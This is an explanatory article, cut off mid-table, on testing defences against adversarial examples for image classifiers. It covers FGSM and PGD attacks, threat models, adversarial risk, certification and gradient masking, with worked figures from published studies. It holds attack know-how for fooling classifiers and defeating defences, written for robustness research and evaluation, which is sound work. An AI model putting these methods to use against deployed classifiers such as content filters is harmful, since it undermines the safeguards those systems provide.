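# Strong black-box attacks as a test of defences against adversarial examples

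## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that an image network classified correctly, changed the pixels by amounts a person can hardly see, and got the network to label every one an ostrich.

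Researchers have proposed many defences since then, and they usually test a defence by attacking it. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and either sends inputs to the model and learns from its answers, or builds adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the real one. Some published defences withstood white-box attacks better than black-box attacks, even though more knowledge of the model should make an attack stronger. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, where the methods developed.

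### Classifiers, scores and the size of a change

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. CIFAR-10, a standard test dataset, has ten labels (cat, ship, truck and so on). Each of its pictures measures 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. From these a neural network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

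$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest score. "Class scores" can mean either the logits or the probabilities.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for x if its distance from x is at most ε and the model misclassifies it. The limit ε puts a number on how slight the alteration must be, and is meant to keep the true answer fixed. If the change is too small to turn an image of a cat into an image of anything else, a model that no longer classifies it as a cat has made a mistake.

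Two measures of distance are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight of those steps. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may do the same to all 3,072 values at once. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up, take the root. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker can spend all of that on one value and move it half the way from black to full brightness, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps. (Papers write the same ℓ∞ limit as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on the pixel scale.)

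Random changes of this size do very little. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations, typically about 0.06 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial examples are rare, so an attacker has to search for them, and the quality of that search matters a great deal.

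The standard measure of a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes one undefended network for comparison, which correctly classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images before an attack and 0.0% after an attack with ε = 8/255.

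### Searching with the gradient

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, so one can compute how fast its output would change if a single input number increased slightly and the others stayed the same. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each input number. It describes the slope at one point and may be a poor guide even a short distance away. Engineers also use gradients in training, where they adjust the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. An attacker adjusts the pixels instead, to raise the loss.

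The simplest attack of this sort takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the true label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

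Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a step as crude as FGSM works by considering a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 picture at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size. If the directions were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the shift would typically be about twice the average weight size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them locally for the explanation to apply. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

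Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the slope afresh each time. It became the standard white-box attack through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and S the set of allowed changes. The attacker starts from a random point within ε of the original picture, computes the gradient there and takes a step of size α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel value that has strayed further than ε from where it began. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 steps of size 2 against CIFAR-10 networks, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. *Auto-ART* (2026), a recent testing framework, uses 100 steps of the same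 size by default.

The extra steps make the attack stronger. One of Mądry and colleagues' defended networks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points.

To test whether a cleverer search could do much better than PGD, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places but reached nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The team conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, which is largely why the field came to treat PGD as the standard test. The conjecture rests on networks whose gradients were informative, so it offers no assurance about defences that cause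 gradient masking, where the gradients become useless but the adversarial examples remain.

### Adversarial training

The network in that experiment owed its resistance to adversarial training, which means attacking a model while it trains and teaching it the right labels for the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

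The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered pictures. In practice, training runs a short PGD attack on each batch and then updates the weights using the altered pictures.

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to generate its examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. That looks less impressive in hindsight, because they used the same one-step attack for training and testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM at large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but showed no resistance to PGD.

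The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counts adversarial training, which here uses PGD, among three families of defence that have proved resilient. The top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an adversarially trained model from 2024, has an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. It was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June 2026. The best defence known for these tiny pictures therefore fails on about one in four of them under attack. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the RobustBench models for this setting were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

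### Levels of access

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and computing it exactly takes the weights. Attackers often have less than that. Suppose that somebody wants to fool a ten-class model and has a picture of a cat:

| What the attacker has | What the model gives back for the cat | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The full model, weights included | All scores, plus the gradient for every pixel value | White-box |
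| Queries that return class scores | "cat 0.71, dog 0.18" and so on | Score-based |
| Queries that return a label | "cat" | Label-only (also "decision-based" or "hard-label") |
| No queries, but a similar model | Nothing before the final attempt | Transfer |

The middle two rows describe query attacks, and all rows except the first describe black-box attacks. An attacker's access can also fall between these levels. NIST uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) add a level between scores and labels, where the model returns scores for only the few most likely classes.

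A paying customer gets roughly the top few scores. Google's image-labelling service has tens of thousands of labels, as Suya and colleagues point out, and ordinary users have no need for a score for every one. According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* reference page, each label returned carries a score between 0 and 1. Google's filter for adult or violent images gives less detail. It returns a grade on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so an attacker could alter a picture many times without seeing the grade change. Google says it uses coarse grades to keep results stable when it upgrades the model. Oddly, Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed explicitly for an attacker who sees just the top few scores.

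Price can also limit how many queries an attacker makes. Google Cloud charges for each feature applied to each image after the first 1,000 units in a month, which are free. Suya and colleagues add rate limits and the risk of arousing suspicion as further constraints. A malware writer may have no way to query the victim's detector before sending the file, while an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, sealed in an encrypted enclave, can query it without limit.

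Real attackers may use simpler methods than optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation.

### What the attacker may know, and what the defender must state

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works, even in black-box settings, where a company can keep its model's weights on its own servers. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Designs leak, so a defence that depends on keeping its design secret is not worth much.

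Some secrets are still legitimate, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying. Fresh randomness for every input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Model weights are also rather poor secrets by these standards. Replacing them means training the model again, and NIST lists model extraction, the attempt to learn about a model by querying it, as an attack in its own right. This is one reason why researchers so often give the attacker the weights in a test, even when they expect a real attacker to lack them. The other reason is that a white-box attacker can always ignore what they know, so a model that withstood every possible white-box attack would also withstand every black-box attack.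 However, a test runs only a few of the possible attacks, so it cannot show that a model withstands them all.

The assumptions about what the attacker knows are part of a threat model, which also specifies the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or a particular one) and capabilities. For images, the capabilities are usually defined by a distance measure and a limit ε on how far the image can be changed. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because it makes claims about a defence falsifiable. Without one, "Our model resists adversarial examples" is either untestable or easily refuted by painting over the picture. A single counterexample within the limit is enough to refute "Our model resists ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5", while counterexamples outside the limit don't count against it. They concede that such limits match real threats badly, since a malware author, for example, does not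 care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. But they think a model that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under looser ones too.

Simple arithmetic on a stated limit can show that a test was bad. Mądry and colleagues noticed that Uri Shaham and co-authors had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, after testing with FGSM only. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey square, and the classifier then has to give them all the same label. No defence could score 70% against that, so the attack had missed trivial adversarial examples. At ε = 8/255 the attacker can't reach the grey square, so this argument doesn't apply. If a model scores 70% after an attack at that limit, there may be no adversarial examples near the pictures it still classifies correctly, or there may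 be many that the attack didn't find, and the score is the same in both cases.

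## What it means when an attack fails

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, described this ambiguity with two quantities. The first is the adversarial risk, a model's average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Writing R for the risk and ℓ for the loss, it is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\varepsilon(x)} \ell\big(m_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

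where m_θ is the model, D the source of the pictures x and their true labels y, and N_ε(x) the set of all inputs within ε of x. The "sup" picks out the largest loss in that set. Adversarial training tries to minimise this same quantity, but nobody can compute it by trying every allowed input. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, so the number of allowed versions of a single picture can run to 3,780 digits.

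A tester therefore picks some attack f and measures the loss on the inputs that f produces. Uesato and colleagues call this the surrogate risk, and they call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\hat R(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)), y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta, f)$$

The formulas are easiest to read when the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then 1 − R̂ is the robust accuracy that papers report, and 1 − R is the true robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Obscurity is the share of pictures that have an adversarial example but for which f did not find one.

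The surrogate risk equals the true risk minus the obscurity, so a designer can improve the reported figure either by removing adversarial examples, which makes the model safer, or by making them harder for f to find, which does not. Uesato and colleagues suspected that many published defences worked in the second way. Their own attack cut the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to about 10%, so its obscurity to the earlier attack was roughly 65 points or more.

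### Why the error goes one way

For each picture, the attack returns one allowed version, and the loss on that version can't exceed the largest loss over all allowed versions. The same is true when the losses are averaged over all pictures, so R̂ ≤ R, and the reported robust accuracy is at least as high as the true one. This holds for any attack that stays within ε. Even random noise gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, though a nearly useless one.

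Ordinary test error is measured on a random sample of pictures, which may be a little easy or a little hard, so the measured error can be too high or too low, but it is right on average. With 10,000 pictures and an accuracy near 50%, it is typically off by about half a percentage point, and more pictures shrink that deviation. A robustness test has this sampling noise too, but it also has error from the attack's misses, which always make the defence look more robust than it is. Testing more pictures doesn't reduce this second error, so a weak attack on a million pictures gives a very precise accuracy figure that may be far too high.

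A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A single adversarial example shows that the model is not robust on that picture, and anybody can check it by measuring its distance from the original and running the model on it. A failed attack rules out only the points it tried. Somebody can refute a claim of 70% robust accuracy on a test set by breaking enough pictures to bring the figure below 70%, but to establish the claim by attacking, they would have to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

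A failed attack can still be evidence that a defence works, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if there had been any. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking this about a proposed test, and testers can often answer it roughly before running anything. If the attack optimises against a different model, they can ask whether a perfect solution there would also fool the model under test. If it follows gradients, they can check whether the defence includes a step that has no useful gradient. When the solution wouldn't transfer or the gradient isn't useful, the test would probably have given the defence a high score whether or not it worked. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable error in applying them.

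### Strong and weak attacks

An attack is strong on a given model if its surrogate risk comes close to the true adversarial risk, and weak if it falls well short. Strength therefore depends on both the attack and the model. Carlini and colleagues note that no attack is strongest on every model, because each relies on assumptions that may hold for some models but not others.

An attack that works well on one defence can fail completely on a weaker one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a large collection of published defences with four attacks, including a gradient-based one called FAB. On one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, FAB reduced accuracy to 44.75%, close to the 44.04% reached by all four attacks together. On another CIFAR-10 defence, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on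 unaltered pictures, while the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

The number of steps is no better a guide to an attack's strength than its reputation. Croce and Hein found that the loss under standard PGD usually levels off after a few steps, so an attack run for a thousand steps may still be weak. They also ran two gradient attacks on one CIFAR-10 model, with the same number of steps per run. The model's accuracy was 89.48% under the attack that used the usual loss and 0.00% under the attack that used a different one.

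Nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can use the definition to measure an attack's strength directly. If a second attack does better than the first, that proves the first was weak on that model. If no other attack does better, the first may be strong, or all of them may be failing for the same reason. Uesato and colleagues would prefer designers to aim for models they call transparent, on which some attack that needs little compute comes close to the worst case. The owner of such a model can find out before deployment how badly it may fail. Adversarial training also needs transparency in practice, because it must repeatedly generate strong adversarial examples with a manageable amount of compute.

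### Combining attacks picture by picture

Different attacks may break different pictures. Suppose that a model classifies ten pictures correctly, that attack A breaks pictures 1 to 4, and that attack B breaks pictures 3 to 7:

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | – | – | – | 60% |
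| Attack B | – | – | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | 50% |
| Either | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | broken | – | – | – | 30% |

A paper that reported the two attacks separately would give 60% and 50%, and a reader would probably take 50% as the model's robust accuracy. But seven of the ten pictures have known adversarial examples, so the true figure can't be above 30%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example worst case, which counts a picture as safe only if every attack failed on it. If c(a(x)) is 1 when the model still classifies picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise, the rule is

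$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ c(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ c(a(x))$$

with the recommended figure on the left (30% here) and the best single attack on the right (50%). One can't work out the left side from the separate accuracies. If the two attacks had broken entirely different pictures, nine would have fallen and the figure would be 10%; if A's four had all been among B's five, it would be 50%.

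Running several attacks and keeping whatever works is itself an attack, so the combined accuracy is still only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, adding another attack can lower the combined accuracy but cannot raise it. Combining attacks also helps when defence P looks better than Q under one attack and worse under another, because the two can be compared by how many pictures each still classifies correctly after every attack has been tried.

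Combining attacks often gains little in practice, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. On most of the CIFAR-10 models Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under the combination was within half a point of accuracy under the best single attack. In one of the larger gaps, accuracy was 31.19% under the best single attack and 29.35% under all four together.

### Certificates

A mathematical proof can limit the true robust accuracy from below. A certificate for a picture is a proof that no change within ε alters the model's label, and the certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. For any one model and test set,

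certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy after an attack.

One of the simplest methods is interval bound propagation. If a pixel value is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the program carries the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 through the network and works out the range of values each neuron could take. If the right class scores higher than every other class throughout the final range, the program has certified the picture.

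The intervals always contain the true values but are usually wider than necessary. Suppose that two neurons both pass on the pixel value x and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the program treats the two neurons as independent and computes an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A missing certificate, like a failed attack, therefore leaves open whether an adversarial example exists, since the method may have been too crude to rule one out.

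Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined interval bounds with a tighter bounding method during training, so that the network learned weights that were easy to certify. This training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, whereas ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss that PGD finds, which is only a lower bound, so the worst loss may not fall.

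Croce and Hein attacked one of the networks trained this way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3. Its certified accuracy was 93.32%, and its accuracy under their combined attack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so only about 64 of the 10,000 test digits remain unsettled. The robust accuracy originally reported for this network was 96.38%, which was too high by at least 2.4 points and at most 3.1. Without a certificate, a tester could have found only the lower of these two limits.

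### How far certificates reach

Brackets this narrow are rare outside small networks built for the purpose. An exact method, which either proves a picture safe or produces an adversarial example, must solve a problem that is NP-complete for common networks, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Faster methods give looser bounds, and how much looser depends heavily on the network. Zhang and colleagues applied three valid methods to one small MNIST network trained to suit interval bounds, and the methods guaranteed 89%, 35% and 2% accuracy at ε = 0.3.

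On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' best certified network had a true robust accuracy between 33.06% and 34.58%. Those bounds are close together, but the network was poor and misclassified more than half of the unaltered pictures. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench scores more than twice as high under attack, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the art at this perturbation size as "robust (yet not certified)". The paper stresses that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A model may be very hard to fool with no way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify and may be easy to fool.

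Much recent work certifies ℓ2 changes by controlling the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's outputs can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is K and the top class leads the runner-up by a margin M, no ℓ2 change smaller than

$$\frac{M}{K\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the label. A large margin means little without a small K. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture on which an ordinary network led by 10.2 and lost the whole lead within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with K = 1 certified a radius of about 0.24. For an ordinary network, one can multiply the constants of the separate layers to get a valid K, but the product is usually so large that the certificate is close to zero. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1.

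Most such networks have had 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It improved certified accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier networks of this kind. But it had to leave out attention, the layer on which transformers depend, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

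Randomized smoothing avoids the need for a special architecture. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, lets any model classify them and takes a vote. If σ is the spread of the noise and p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64. The guarantee covers the voting system, not the original model, and it holds only with high probability because the program estimates the vote shares from a sample. Greater confidence takes more copies.

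*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports some of the better recent figures for certificates of this type: 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. These certificates are far from covering the usual ℓ∞ limit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, and the method certifies only 12.5% at a radius of 2.0.

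Even where certificates are available, they have limits. Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates cover particular test pictures and prove nothing about new ones. Certification software can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a published program with flaws that let it certify 98.42% of MNIST digits at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that limit. A successful attack can expose a false certificate, just as it can expose a false claim of robustness based on weak attacks.

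### Does the worst case matter?

Carlini and colleagues argue that the right way to test a defence depends on why somebody wants to measure robustness. They give three reasons for measuring it: to keep out attackers, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to compare machine perception with human perception. This is their reply to the possible objection that a defence need only stop the attackers it will actually meet, since real attackers rarely find the worst case.

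A company that runs a spam filter on its own servers may reasonably want to know what a spammer without the weights can do. But spammers can choose their methods, so what matters is the most damage that anyone with that level of access could do. The filter's accuracy against any single attack run under the same restrictions is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A tester can fairly limit what the attacker has access to, but has much less reason to limit the attacker's skill or patience. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

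The other two reasons hardly depend on whether the attacker is realistic. If people still recognise a picture after a tiny change and a model doesn't, the model processes pictures differently from people, whoever made the change. A self-driving car may also encounter a rare and unlucky input without any attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but someone who deliberately searches for failures with full access to the weights may find it quickly.

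## Gradient masking and why it misleads

A gradient attack often misses adversarial examples because the gradient doesn't lead to them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, called this gradient masking and argued that many potential defences only mask gradients. One of their examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar training picture. As a pixel changes, the label stays the same and then jumps, so the attack has no gradient to follow. An attacker can still compute adversarial examples on a smoothed version of the classifier, and these often work on the original.

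Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes a masking function that anybody could add to a finished network with one line of code:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With c = 255 and pixel values between 0 and 1, h rounds each value up to the next level that an ordinary image file can store. A picture loaded from such a file passes through unchanged, so the network labels it as before. But h is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its random starting point. A working attack reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%, but with h added, the network would score about as well under PGD as it does on images with random noise added.

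Goodfellow also counts gradients as masked when they are tiny, noisy or in the wrong direction, and he notes that a designer can mask gradients unintentionally.

### Defences that block the gradient by design

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for gradient masking that necessarily follows from a defence's design rather than being learned by a network in training. They found three kinds.

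Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because the defence contains a step with no usable slope or because of numerical error. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips one digit, so the encoding has no usable slope. The designers had to invent a special attack to test their networks, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%.

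Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify a picture. One such defence for ImageNet photographs enlarges the picture by a random amount, from 299 pixels across to at most 330, and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. A step that raises the loss for one size and position may do nothing for the next. The designers tested the defence with an attack on a small fixed set of size and position combinations and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. But there are only about 12,500 combinations, and averaging the gradient over a fresh random sample of them at each step is good enough. Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

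Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in very long computations. PixelDefend tries to clean a picture before classifying it by working through the pixels and replacing their values with more probable ones close by. A network estimates how probable each value is, given the pixels before it. Differentiating through this process means multiplying the slopes of thousands of successive steps. If each of 1,000 steps contributed a factor of 0.9, the product would be about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With a factor of 1.1 it would be about 10⁴¹, which is too large for the same format. PixelDefend's designers gave vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required as reasons for not attacking the whole system, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

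### Masking that a network learns

Training on FGSM examples can produce gradient masking without anyone intending it, which explains why Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that such training can succeed in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Or its loss surface may become curved near each picture, so that a single gradient step fails to find the changes that would raise the loss. The training loss is low in both cases, and nothing in the training objective favours the robust network.

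Kurakin and others had trained a large ImageNet network on one-step attacks for an earlier paper. As well as getting the network used to these attacks, the training made them produce pictures that were easier to classify. In an ordinary network of the same design, the changes made by a one-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction). In the trained network it was 0.02. The trained network's gradient was larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10, but its loss surface was so sharply curved that the gradient was a poor guide beyond the immediate neighbourhood. A different, undefended network misclassified 39.2% of the one-step examples made on the ordinary network, but only 31.1% of those made on the trained one.

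*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports an extreme case. A CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 16/255 correctly classified 71% of unaltered images, 88.5% of images perturbed by FGSM at the same ε, and none perturbed by PGD. In such networks, the loss along the gradient direction rises steeply and then quickly falls, so FGSM's single full-sized step overshoots the peak.

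The change can happen abruptly during training, and researchers then call it catastrophic overfitting. In one network that Pan (2026) followed in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data, while the network went on resisting FGSM. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every few batches, and found that nearly all of the fall took place within 75 batches, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose. Robust accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network, so even a multi-step attack can miss the collapse if it takes too few steps.

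More careful adversarial training can also mask gradients. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that TRADES, a widely used variant, does so under some training settings.

### Large logits

Pan suggests that the masking comes partly from the logits. A network can widen the gap between its top two logits without changing any label, and this alone can make the gradient vanish.

Take two classes and logits (3, 1). Softmax gives the first class a probability p of 0.88. If that class is correct, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, is

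$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\big(\nabla_x z_1 - \nabla_x z_2\big)$$

and the factor 1 − p is about 0.12. Now multiply both logits by 100. The logits (300, 100) give the same label, and the network makes the same decision on every other picture too, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. But 1 − p is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The logit gradients in the brackets are 100 times larger than before, which makes no difference once the program multiplies them by zero.

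Small gradients alone wouldn't hurt PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, since it uses only their signs. The attack still works with values as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, but it fails once rounding turns the gradients into zeros, which have no sign.

Croce and Hein found gradient masking in a published CIFAR-10 defence by Matan Atzmon and co-authors. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 79.67% after an attack by Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss was enough to make PGD much more effective. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and co-authors had themselves reported a similar figure, 43.17%, but anyone who ran only Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss would have overstated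 the network's robust accuracy by at least 39 points.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where y is the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With a third class at 0, the logits (3, 1, 0) and (300, 100, 0) both give −2/3. Using a version of this loss aimed at particular wrong labels, Auto-PGD alone brought Atzmon's network down to 41.16%.

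Other models have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a training method that gives extra weight to images near a class boundary. Rescaling the logits by a factor of ten inside PGD lowered the method's robust accuracy by about 11%.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in undefended networks trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on all three of their convolutional networks because numerical error turned the gradients into zeros. The ratio loss uses the third-largest logit, but the networks had only two classes, marked and blank, so the researchers had to adapt the formula before their attacks worked. They knew of no earlier case of gradient masking in a network that nobody had tried to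 defend.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues reviewed the papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected the nine defences whose designers claimed security against white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof of it. This excluded two defences with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. They attacked each of the nine under the conditions its designers had set.

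| Defence | What it does | Test data | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from patches | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
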